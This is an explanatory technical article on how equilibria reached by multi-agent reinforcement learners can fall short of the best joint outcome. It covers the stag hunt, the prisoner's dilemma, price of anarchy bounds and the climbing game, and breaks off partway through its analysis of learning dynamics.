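# How far learned equilibria fall short of the best outcome in multi-agent reinforcement learning

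## What do Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality mean for agents that learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots carrying shelves around a warehouse, learn at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent's reward depends partly on the behaviour of the others, which keeps changing because they are learning too.

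A single agent's goal is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward on average. With several agents there may be no such behaviour, because what is best for one depends on what the others do and may come at their expense. Researchers therefore adopted the Nash equilibrium as a target from game theory, the mathematical study of decision-makers whose choices affect one another. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. However, all the agents may still earn less than they would in some other arrangement open to them, and learning agents often end up in this position.

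### Games with states

The usual model is the stochastic game, which machine-learning researchers also call a Markov game. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. In the version that Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, set out, a game has these parts:

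- a finite set of $n$ agents;
- a finite set of states, each a full description of the situation (in the warehouse, where every robot and shelf stands);
- for each agent $i$, a finite set of actions $A_i$;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R_i(s, a)$, which depends on the state $s$ and on the actions $a$ of all the agents;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$;
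- a discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

At every time step, all agents observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each then receives its own reward, and the environment moves to the next state.

An agent's policy $\pi_i$ is its rule of behaviour: for each state, it gives a probability to each action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The policies of all agents taken together form the joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that an agent collects in an episode, one run of the game from start to end. Chance enters through the policies and the transitions, so the quantity to compare is the expected return:

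$$G_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The return $G_i$ depends on the whole joint policy $\pi$, of which agent $i$ controls only one component.

In many practical tasks, no agent sees the full state. A warehouse robot, for example, may observe only the few squares around it, so its policy has to work from the history of its own observations. The definitions that follow stay the same in this setting, which Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) use in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

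### Best response and equilibrium

Suppose that every agent but one stops learning and keeps a fixed policy. The remaining agent, $i$, now faces an ordinary single-agent problem, because the others behave like any other part of the environment. A policy that solves this problem is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} G_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others:

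$$\pi_i \in BR_i(\pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Learning algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium only approximately, so theorems usually refer to an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes each agent as running a loop that keeps improving its own policy against the others. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy at which all $n$ loops have stopped at once, which makes it a natural place for learning to end. The criterion leaves out improvements that two agents would have to make together, because each loop changes only one agent's policy.

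John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that best respond to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán credits Fink and Takahashi with independently proving in 1964 that equilibria also exist in games with states, known as stochastic games, whatever the rewards.

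Nash ended the note by observing that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this need not be true in other games. Reporting that agents converged to a Nash equilibrium therefore describes their performance in games like chess, but gives little information about it in other games.

### Pareto optimality

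To say that one outcome is better than another for a whole group, economists use a criterion named after Vilfredo Pareto. A joint policy $\pi'$ Pareto-dominates $\pi$ when it makes some agent better off and none worse off:

$$G_i(\pi') \ge G_i(\pi) \ \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad G_i(\pi') > G_i(\pi) \ \text{ for some } i$$

A joint policy is Pareto-optimal when no other joint policy dominates it. This is a weak criterion, since even a division in which one agent takes everything can be Pareto-optimal, because any change would leave that agent with less. But if a joint policy is not Pareto-optimal, switching to one that dominates it would make at least one agent better off and none worse off.

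The Nash condition concerns how a change by one agent affects that agent's return, while the Pareto condition concerns how changes by any number of agents affect everyone's return. Neither condition implies the other, as two games small enough to check by hand show. Each game has a single state and lasts one step, so a table can describe it completely. Each cell gives agent 1's reward first.

### The stag hunt

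Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to go after a stag or a hare. It takes both of them to bring down the stag. One hunter can catch a hare alone. Christianos and colleagues use these rewards:

| | Agent 2: stag | Agent 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

When both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to the hare gets 3 instead of 4, and when both hunt hares, a hunter who switches to the stag gets 0 instead of 2, so neither hunter has a reason to switch in either case. In the other two cells, the lone stag hunter gets 0 and would get 2 by switching to the hare. The game therefore has two equilibria in deterministic policies, and (stag, stag) Pareto-dominates (hare, hare). Two hunters who have settled on hares each earn half of what they could, but neither can do better by switching alone.

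In a third equilibrium, each hunter goes for the stag with probability 2/3 and earns about 2.67 on average, which is also worse for both than hunting the stag together.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the second game each agent can cooperate with its partner or defect. Garrido-Merchán works it through with these rewards:

| | Agent 2: cooperate | Agent 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
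| **Agent 1: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its partner cooperates, an agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore each agent's best response whether the other cooperates or defects, so (defect, defect) is the only equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal, since mutual cooperation would give both agents 3 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is far from an equilibrium because either agent can gain 2 by defecting. It counts as an ε-approximate equilibrium only if ε is at least 2, which is twice each agent's equilibrium payoff.

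### Two different ways to end up badly

The two games can look alike on a graph of rewards over training. Both agents' rewards rise for a while, then level off well below the best outcome in the payoff table.

In the stag hunt, agents fall short of the best outcome when they settle on the worse equilibrium, even though they would have no reason to leave the better one if they reached it. Game theorists call the problem of which equilibrium players reach "equilibrium selection", and a learning algorithm can handle it well or badly. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so an algorithm that always found it would still give each agent a payoff of 1. The shortfall there comes from the game itself, or from choosing equilibrium as the target.

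Better exploration or a better starting point might lead agents in a stag hunt to hunt the stag together, but getting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the game. One way is to give each agent the sum of both rewards, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán insists that a designer who does this should report it as solving a different problem. Cooperation can also become an equilibrium of the repeated game when the same agents keep meeting and their policies can depend on past play.

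Agents can also fail to reach any equilibrium. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. For any fixed pair of choices, the loser gains by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Learners restricted to deterministic policies cannot represent that solution and cycle through the four pairs of choices for as long as training lasts. A low or flat reward curve can therefore mean that the agents have reached a bad equilibrium, the game's only equilibrium, or no equilibrium. Telling these cases apart requires examining the game and the agents' best responses.

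### Which games allow which failure

How far the agents' interests agree settles part of the question in advance. In a common-reward game all agents always receive the same reward. Most benchmarks for cooperative agents have this form. A no-conflict game is more general: the rewards may differ, but the same joint policies are best for every agent. Christianos and colleagues write this as

$$\arg\max_{\pi} G_i(\pi) = \arg\max_{\pi} G_j(\pi) \quad \text{for all agents } i, j$$

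The stag hunt is a no-conflict game, since both hunters like (stag, stag) best. It is not a common-reward game, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0 while the other gets 3.

In every no-conflict game, the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. It gives each agent the highest return that any joint policy could give it, so no agent can gain by changing its own policy. For the same reason, no other joint policy can Pareto-dominate it. When learners in a common-reward or no-conflict game settle on a Pareto-dominated equilibrium, they have therefore selected poorly, because a better equilibrium exists.

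That guarantee does not hold in a mixed-motive game, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Agent 1 would most like to defect while agent 2 cooperates, and agent 2 would most like the reverse, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A mixed-motive game may have several equilibria of different quality, or only bad ones, so each game has to be examined separately. In two-player zero-sum games, where the agents' interests conflict completely, every joint policy is Pareto-optimal because one agent's gain is the other's loss. No other outcome can therefore be better for both agents than an equilibrium.

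### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Two hunters who both know the payoff table may still hunt hares if neither is sure what the other will do. In their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two ways in which one equilibrium can be stronger than another. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant when it Pareto-dominates all the others, as (stag, stag) does in the stag hunt. It is risk-dominant, roughly, when it is the safer bet for a player who does not know what the other will do.

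Let $p$ be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. Going for the stag earns $4p$ on average, and going for the hare earns $3p + 2(1-p)$. The stag is the better choice when

$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A hunter who thinks the partner is only slightly more likely than not to cooperate should still take the hare, because at even odds hunting the stag yields 2 on average and taking the hare yields 2.5.

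For games with two players and two actions, Harsanyi and Selten's exact test multiplies what the two players would each lose by deviating from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter loses $4 - 3 = 1$ by leaving (stag, stag) and $2 - 0 = 2$ by leaving (hare, hare). The products are 1 for the stag equilibrium and 4 for the hare equilibrium, so (hare, hare) is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the threshold for $p$ is a player's loss at the hare equilibrium divided by the sum of that player's losses at the two equilibria, $2/(1+2)$.

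The threshold does not depend on how bad the worse equilibrium is. Garrido-Merchán uses another stag hunt, in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does and a lone stag hunter still gets 1. The deviation losses are still 1 and 2 and the threshold is still two thirds, although the worse equilibrium gives three quarters of the better one's payoff instead of half. How much agents lose in a bad equilibrium is therefore separate from how easily they fall into it. The two kinds of dominance do not always conflict. If the shared stag were worth 6 to each hunter in the first table, the threshold would drop to two fifths and (stag, stag) would be dominant in both senses.

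For learners, $p$ depends on the partner's current policy, so it changes during training. When each hunter shifts towards its best response, both drift to the hare if they both start below two thirds and to the stag if they both start above it. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Theorists have not agreed on whether rational players should choose the payoff-dominant or the risk-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten first favoured payoff dominance, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995.

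### Three families of learning algorithms

Current algorithms store policies and estimates of return in neural networks, which is what "deep" means in deep reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) sorts these algorithms into three families by how much the agents share while they train.

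In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL), the oldest example, each agent's network estimates the expected return from each of its actions, called a Q-value, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability, the exploration rate, it instead picks an action uniformly at random so that it keeps learning about the alternatives. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) learns a policy directly. One network, the actor, gives the probabilities of the actions, and a second, the critic, estimates the expected return. The actor makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and a limit on the size of each update keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. The weakness of all these methods is that each agent's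 environment changes whenever the other agents learn.

Algorithms with centralised critics keep one actor per agent but give the critic more information. In multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), the critic estimates the return from the state of the whole environment, while each actor uses its own agent's observations. In MADDPG, a related method, the critic also takes in the actions of all the agents. Because only training requires the critic, the agents can afterwards act separately on what each observes. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

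Value decomposition applies the same arrangement to Q-values. These algorithms assume a common reward and learn the value of the team's joint action as a combination of one value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' values. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network and requires the best joint action to consist of the actions that look best to each agent separately. This requirement saves a lot of computation. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but with QMIX each agent only has to compare its own ten. The requirement also limits the games whose rewards the network can represent correctly.

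All three families can use parameter sharing, in which all the agents use one neural network. An extra input identifies the agent, so the agents can still behave differently.

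## How large can the gap between an equilibrium and the best outcome be?

In a common-reward game, the gap has no upper limit. The best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but the same game can have another equilibrium that is worse by any amount. Every equilibrium is guaranteed to earn some fixed share of the best outcome only in narrower classes of games, mostly those in which each extra agent working on something adds less than the one before.

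### A two-action game with an unbounded gap

The best joint policy of a common-reward game is an equilibrium, as in every no-conflict game, because it already gives each agent the highest return it could get. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits this point to Marschak and Radner (1972) and adds that the time needed to find the best entry in the payoff table grows only linearly with the table's size. But the table soon becomes too large to search as the number of agents grows.

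To see how bad another equilibrium can be, take two agents who each have a risky and a safe action. Both receive the number in the cell, where $M$ and $P$ are positive:

| | Agent 2: risky | Agent 2: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: risky** | $M$ | $-P$ |
| **Agent 1: safe** | $-P$ | $0$ |

If both agents play safe, switching alone lowers an agent's reward from 0 to $-P$, so (safe, safe) is an equilibrium. The pair (risky, risky) is also an equilibrium, because switching alone lowers the reward from $M$ to $-P$. Agents that settle on the safe equilibrium get $M$ less than they would at the risky one. This holds for every $M$, however large, and every $P$, however small. Garrido-Merchán proves the corresponding proposition with the same game, writing $K$ for $M$.

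A change of units can make $M$ larger, as when a designer counts cents instead of dollars. Dividing the loss by the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the table removes the units and gives $M/(M+P)$. When $P$ equals $M$, agents in the bad equilibrium lose half of that difference. When $P$ is $M/99$, they lose 99% of it.

The total loss is even larger in long tasks. If the agents play this game at every step and always play safe, they lose $M$ each time, for a discounted total of $M/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is $100M$. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) derives a gap of the same form, $2a/(1-\beta)$, for a repeated game with discount factor $\beta$ and a loss of $2a$ per step.

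### Price of anarchy and price of stability

Economists and computer scientists usually express the gap as a ratio. Let $W(\pi)$ be total welfare, the sum of all agents' expected returns, and let $E$ be the set of equilibria. The price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, compares the best achievable welfare with the worst equilibrium. The price of stability compares it with the best equilibrium:

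$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{\min_{\pi \in E} W(\pi)}, \qquad \text{PoS} = \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{\max_{\pi \in E} W(\pi)}$$

For games with costs instead of rewards, the ratio is the equilibrium's cost divided by the lowest achievable cost, so a ratio of 1 again means that the equilibrium is as good as the best outcome.

Together, the two ratios distinguish a poor choice of equilibrium from a game whose equilibria are all bad. In the stag hunt, the best total is 8 and the hare equilibrium gives 4, so the price of anarchy is 2. The price of stability is 1 because the best outcome, hunting the stag together, is itself an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, both ratios are 3. Garrido-Merchán points out that the difference between the ratios is what better equilibrium selection could recover. In a common-reward game whose best return is positive, the price of stability is always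 1.

Pigou's network is the standard example of a loss that no selection method can recover. A large number of drivers, each too small to affect congestion alone, travel from one town to another by one of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers using it. As long as any driver is on the wide road, the narrow one is faster, so everyone moves to the narrow road and spends an hour on it. A planner would instead minimise the average travel time,

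$$x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$$

The average travel time is lowest where its derivative, $2x - 1$, is zero, which is at $x = 1/2$. With half the drivers on each road, the average is $1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4$ of an hour. The ratio of the equilibrium average to this one is $1/(3/4) = 4/3$. This is both the price of anarchy and the price of stability, since the network has only one equilibrium.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any such network, however large, if travel times rise linearly with traffic. Better learning cannot improve on the equilibrium in Pigou's network, because every driver is already choosing the fastest road. A toll can reduce the average travel time. If drivers on the narrow road pay a charge worth $x$ hours, they act as if the road took $2x$ hours, and half of them return to the wide road.

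Giving agents more options can also make their equilibrium worse. In Braess's paradox, drivers choose between two routes, each made up of one road that takes an hour and one whose travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers on it. Traffic splits evenly, and everyone travels for 1.5 hours. If a shortcut that takes no time connects the two congestible roads, every driver uses both of them and the journey takes 2 hours. The best achievable time is still 1.5 hours, so the shortcut raises the price of anarchy from 1 to 4/3. Agents that do worse after a designer gives them more actions may therefore have learned correctly.

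Both ratios also depend on which joint policies count as achievable. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers looking for a victim behind one of two doors, each with a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They share a reward of 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one and −20 if they split up. A planner who saw both signals could earn 6 on average. Rescuers who cannot communicate do best by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door, which earns 0 on average. The shortfall of 6 therefore comes entirely from keeping the signals private. If the penalty for splitting up is only −2, they do best by following their signals, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.64.

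### Why ratios can mislead

In the two-action game, the price of anarchy is $M/0$, which is undefined. Adding the same nonzero constant to every payoff makes the ratio defined without affecting any agent's choices, since the differences between payoffs stay the same. But the ratio then depends on the constant. With $M = 10$, adding 1 to every payoff gives a ratio of 11, adding 100 gives 1.1, and subtracting 5 gives −1, although the agents lose 10 in each case.

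This sensitivity affects published bounds too. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) examines congestion games, where agents choose resources such as roads or machines and the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it. If the cost for $x$ users is $ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ nonnegative, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2. But a realistic cost can have a negative $b$. For example, if a machine takes one second for the first task and two for each later one, because it needs a second to reset, then $x$ tasks take $2x - 1$ seconds. The bound does not cover this cost, even though it is positive for any possible number of users.

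Once they allow such formulas, the ratio has no limit. Their example has two agents with two strategies each. Each agent's cost is $w$ in one equilibrium, 1 in the other, and $w+1$ outside equilibrium, where $w$ can be any number above 1. Subtracting these costs from $w$ gives payoffs of 0, $w-1$ and $-1$, which are the payoffs of the two-action game with $M = w-1$ and $P = 1$. The sign of $b$ can therefore be the only difference between cost formulas with the classical bound of 5/2 and formulas with an unbounded ratio.

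The ratio between the equilibrium outcome and the best outcome is informative when zero has a real meaning, as it does for travel times or the number of items collected. Rewards for learning agents often mix bonuses with arbitrary penalties. In those cases, it is safer to report the difference from the best return, along with the range of possible returns.

### The smoothness argument

Most bounds on the price of anarchy rest on an argument that Tim Roughgarden put in general form under the name smoothness. Let $C_i$ be agent $i$'s cost and $C$ the total cost. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$, if every pair of outcomes $a$ and $a^*$ satisfies

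$$\sum_i C_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(a^*) + \mu\, C(a)$$

On the left-hand side, each agent in turn switches to its part of $a^*$ while the others stay at $a$. The condition limits the total cost of these separate switches.

Now let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ the best outcome. No agent can lower its cost by switching alone, so each $C_i(a)$ is at most $C_i(a_i^*, a_{-i})$. Adding up over the agents and applying the smoothness condition gives

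$$C(a) \le \sum_i C_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(a^*) + \mu\, C(a)$$

Moving $\mu\, C(a)$ to the left and dividing by $1-\mu$ shows that the equilibrium's cost is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimal cost. Congestion games with the cost formulas above and nonnegative coefficients are smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, which gives the 5/2 bound.

The argument relies on equilibrium only for the fact that agents do not gain by switching to one fixed alternative. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, it does at least as well on average as it would have done by always playing its best single action. Learners with no regret satisfy the same inequality on average over time, so the bound applies to their average outcome even if their behaviour never settles down.

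Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, extend the argument to games with states. In their setting, each agent has its own local state, such as a robot's position, and its next state depends only on its own state and action. Each agent chooses its actions from its local state alone, but its reward can depend on what everyone does. With $v$ as the welfare at one step and $r_i$ as agent $i$'s reward, their condition is

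$$\sum_i \left[ r_i(s,a) - r_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}, a_i^*, a_{-i}) \right] \le (1+\mu)\, v(s,a) - \lambda\, v(s^*, a^*)$$

for every pair of states and actions at every step, now with $\mu \ge 0$.

To use it, suppose that the agents are at an equilibrium $\pi$ and that agent $i$ alone switches to its part of the best joint policy $\pi^*$. The other agents' states do not depend on agent $i$, so they move exactly as before. One can therefore combine agent $i$'s path under $\pi^*$ with everyone else's path under $\pi$ and apply the condition step by step. Summing over steps and agents, and using the fact that no agent gains by switching, gives

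$$0 \le \sum_i \left[ G_i(\pi) - G_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) \right] \le (1+\mu)\, W(\pi) - \lambda\, W(\pi^*)$$

Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the best welfare that local policies allow. If the agents' possible gains from switching add up to ε instead of zero, the guaranteed welfare drops by $\varepsilon/(1+\mu)$. Zhang and colleagues define the price of anarchy as the share of the best welfare achieved, the inverse of the ratio used above, so their bounds lie between 0 and 1.

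Equilibria can be good at each step separately and still be poor over the whole game. In a counterexample by Zhang and colleagues, two agents choose between A and B, and the choice fixes their rewards for the next two steps. Those two steps, treated as separate games, have equilibria worth at least half of the best outcome. Over the whole game, both agents receive 2 if they both choose A, 4 if they both choose B and 1 if they differ. In the worst equilibrium, each picks A with probability 3/4 and earns 1.75, which is less than half (7/16) of the best return.

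### Guarantees from diminishing returns

Zhang and colleagues apply their bound to a covering game, in which robots move around a grid and the team earns the value of all the treasure within their reach. If each robot's reward is the team's total, or the amount the team would lose without that robot, every equilibrium achieves at least half the best welfare.

The one-step version shows where the half comes from. If every robot stays at its equilibrium position and we add a copy of each at its position in the best arrangement, the originals and copies together cover at least as much treasure as the best arrangement. Each copy adds at most what its original could contribute by moving there, which at equilibrium is no more than the original contributes now. A robot's current contribution is the treasure that only it covers, so these contributions add up to at most the equilibrium's total. The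 copies therefore add at most that total, and the best arrangement is worth at most twice the equilibrium.

Splitting the value differently when several robots cover the same treasure raises the guarantee to $1 - 1/e$, about 63%. In simulations with three robots on a seven-by-seven grid, all three reward schemes produced welfare of around 50 out of about 70, or about 71%. This is consistent with the bounds, but the robots may not have reached the worst equilibrium in training.

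The covering game has diminishing returns because a robot adds less when others already cover part of its area. A reward function with this property is called submodular, and it is monotone if adding a visit never lowers the reward. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) also allows diminishing returns over time. In its main example, drones monitor traffic, and checking a road is worth less if a drone checked it recently.

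Their algorithm trains the agents one after another. Each agent finds its best policy given the policies of those before it, using only its own current position and its last $m$ positions. The guarantee depends on a number $c_m$ between 0 and 1, the largest fraction by which visits more than $m$ steps old can reduce the value of a visit now. For two or more agents, the resulting joint policy earns at least

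$$\frac{1-c_m}{2-c_m}$$

of the best possible return, minus an error from estimating rewards by sampling. The comparison is demanding, since the best possible return allows every agent to see the whole team's history.

The guaranteed share falls from one half when old visits have no effect ($c_m = 0$) to zero when they can make a new visit worthless ($c_m = 1$). In the traffic example, $c_m = e^{-\beta(m+1)}$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which a road regains its value. With $\beta = 0.4$, the guaranteed share is about 25% for an agent that remembers no earlier positions and about 44% for one that remembers three. The computation needed grows exponentially with the memory length $m$.

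The proof assumes that the designer knows how each agent moves, that agents do not affect each other's movements, and that the exact reward for any set of visits is available during training. The reward must also be non-negative, monotone and submodular. Unlike the bound for the covering game, the guarantee applies only to the policy that this algorithm produces. Agents that learn simultaneously could reach an equilibrium with a lower return.

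### What rules out the unbounded case

The two-action game violates the condition of Zhang and colleagues when (safe, safe) is the current outcome and (risky, risky) is the alternative. Each agent would lose $P$ by switching alone, so the left side of the condition is $2P$. The right side is $(1+\mu) \cdot 0 - \lambda M$, which is negative for any positive $\lambda$.

Making the payoffs non-negative does not help much. Adding $P$ to every payoff gives $P$ at the bad equilibrium and $M+P$ at the good one, so no valid guarantee can exceed $P/(M+P)$, which approaches zero as $M$ grows. Decoupled dynamics do not help either. They let a bound for single steps extend to whole episodes, but the gap in this game is unlimited even with only one state.

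The assumption of diminishing returns rules out this game. Starting from (safe, safe), the first agent to take the risky action lowers the reward by $P$, and the second raises it by $M+P$, so the second agent adds more than the first. Any task that needs several agents at once, such as lifting a box too heavy for one robot, has this structure. The guarantee of one half applies when agents can substitute for each other, but not when a task requires them to act together.

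### Will learners stay in the worst equilibrium?

A bound on the worst equilibrium may be too pessimistic if learning never ends there. Piliouras and colleagues show that this happens in the standard examples behind the 5/2 bound. In one of them, three agents each choose between a bundle of three resources and a bundle of two. Each agent has a cost of 5 if all choose three, and 2 if all choose two. Choosing three is an equilibrium only because an agent that switches alone would still have a cost of 5. If the other agents have any chance of choosing the smaller bundle, the larger one has a strictly higher cost. Learners that start near this equilibrium therefore move away from it.

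The indifference comes from how theorists build these examples to reach the bound exactly. Every inequality in the smoothness argument must then hold with equality, so agents must be equally well off if they switch. Piliouras and colleagues prove that, under a broad class of gradient-like learning rules, the set of starting policies that lead to these equilibria (their basin of attraction) has zero volume. Small changes to the costs can make the equilibria stable, but they add that the basin then remains negligibly small. Equilibria in which agents randomise are also generally unstable in potential games, which include all common-reward games. The 7/16 equilibrium in the counterexample by Zhang and colleagues is one of these. The worst stable equilibrium in that game, with both agents choosing A, earns half of the best return.

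Learning can also do worse than every equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues consider two identical roads whose travel time is proportional to their traffic. In the only equilibrium, half the drivers use each road, which is also the best arrangement. But if drivers react too strongly to the latest travel times, most of them crowd onto one road, then onto the other, and never settle. As they react more strongly, the average travel time approaches twice the optimum. If travel time grows with the $p$-th power of traffic, the average approaches $2^p$ times the optimum. The price of anarchy is 1 in these games, so it doesn't capture this loss.

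The objection about instability does not apply to the two-action game, because (safe, safe) is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any agent that switches alone does worse. Here it loses $P$. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* proves that every strict equilibrium of a shared-reward game is a local optimum for gradient learning. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) shows that agents that start close enough to a strict equilibrium reach it in a finite number of steps, including in games with states.

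How close they must start depends on $M$ and $P$. If the partner takes the risky action with probability $p$, the risky action pays $pM - (1-p)P$ on average and the safe action pays $-pP$. The risky action is better when

$$p > \frac{P}{M + 2P}$$

If both agents start below this threshold, each moves further towards the safe action. With $M = 10$, the threshold is about 0.08 for $P = 1$, 0.33 for $P = 10$ and 0.48 for $P = 100$. Increasing $M$ with $P$ fixed makes the loss larger, but fewer starting policies lead to it. If both grow in proportion, the loss increases and the threshold stays the same.

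*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) measures this with the average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by the size of its basin. The paper models learning with replicator dynamics, in which an action's probability grows faster the more it outperforms the agent's current average. In a stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, the hare equilibrium attracts about 73.6% of starting policies. The two-action game with $P = M$ follows the same equations, with the good equilibrium in place of the hare equilibrium. The safe equilibrium therefore attracts the other 26.4%, whatever the size of $M$. The game's average price of anarchy is about 1.36, although its ordinary price of anarchy has no finite value.

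Piliouras and colleagues obtain a similar result for their version of the game, in which $P$ is 1. The learners' cost, averaged over starting policies, is at most twice the optimal cost, even when the cost of the worst equilibrium is $w$ times the optimal cost. They also show that subtracting a constant from the costs can make the ratio of average to optimal cost arbitrarily large without changing what the agents do, so averaging does not remove the problem with ratios.

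The threshold in the two-action game is always below one half, so agents that start with equal probability on both actions reach the good equilibrium. That equilibrium is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, although Garrido-Merchán presents the game as a conflict between the two. An agent that deviates while the other stays loses $M+P$ at the good equilibrium and $P$ at the bad one. The same holds in every common-reward game with two agents, two actions each and two strict equilibria of different value. With more agents or more actions, the better equilibrium can lose this advantage, and agents that start by choosing at random can then end up in the worse one.

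## Why do learning agents settle on the worse equilibrium?

A learning agent estimates the value of an action from the rewards that followed it, and those rewards depend on what its partners did. Early in training, partners act almost at random. An action that yields a high reward only when a partner takes one particular action therefore gets a low estimate, so the agent takes it less often, which gives the partner less reason to learn the matching action. This can lead to the worse equilibrium even in a common-reward game with two agents and three actions each.

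### Two games with three actions

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced two small common-reward games that researchers still use as tests. Both agents receive the number in the cell. The tables follow the layout of Papoudakis and colleagues, in which agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 the column. This is the climbing game:

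| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The game has two equilibria in deterministic policies: (row 3, column 1), worth 11, and (row 2, column 2), worth 7. The cells worth 6 and 5 are not equilibria, because agent 1 gains by moving from the 6 to row 2, and agent 2 gains by moving from the 5 to column 2.

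In the penalty game, $k$ is a penalty of zero or less:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |

When $k$ is negative, the game has three deterministic equilibria, two worth 10 in opposite corners of the payoff matrix and one worth 2 in the centre. If both agents risk aiming for a corner but choose different ones, they receive $k$.

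Except where a source is named, the averages, thresholds and fitted values below are original calculations from these two tables.

### From random play to 7

Suppose that each agent in the climbing game starts with a partner who picks all three actions equally often. The average rewards are then:

| Agent 1's action | Average reward | Agent 2's action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3.7 | Column 1 | −6.3 |
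| Row 2 | −7.7 | Column 2 | −5.7 |
| Row 3 | −6.3 | Column 3 | 1.7 |

Row 1 and column 3 look best by a wide margin, and they are the only actions that can never bring a penalty of −30. Both agents therefore begin to play them, which gives a reward of 5.

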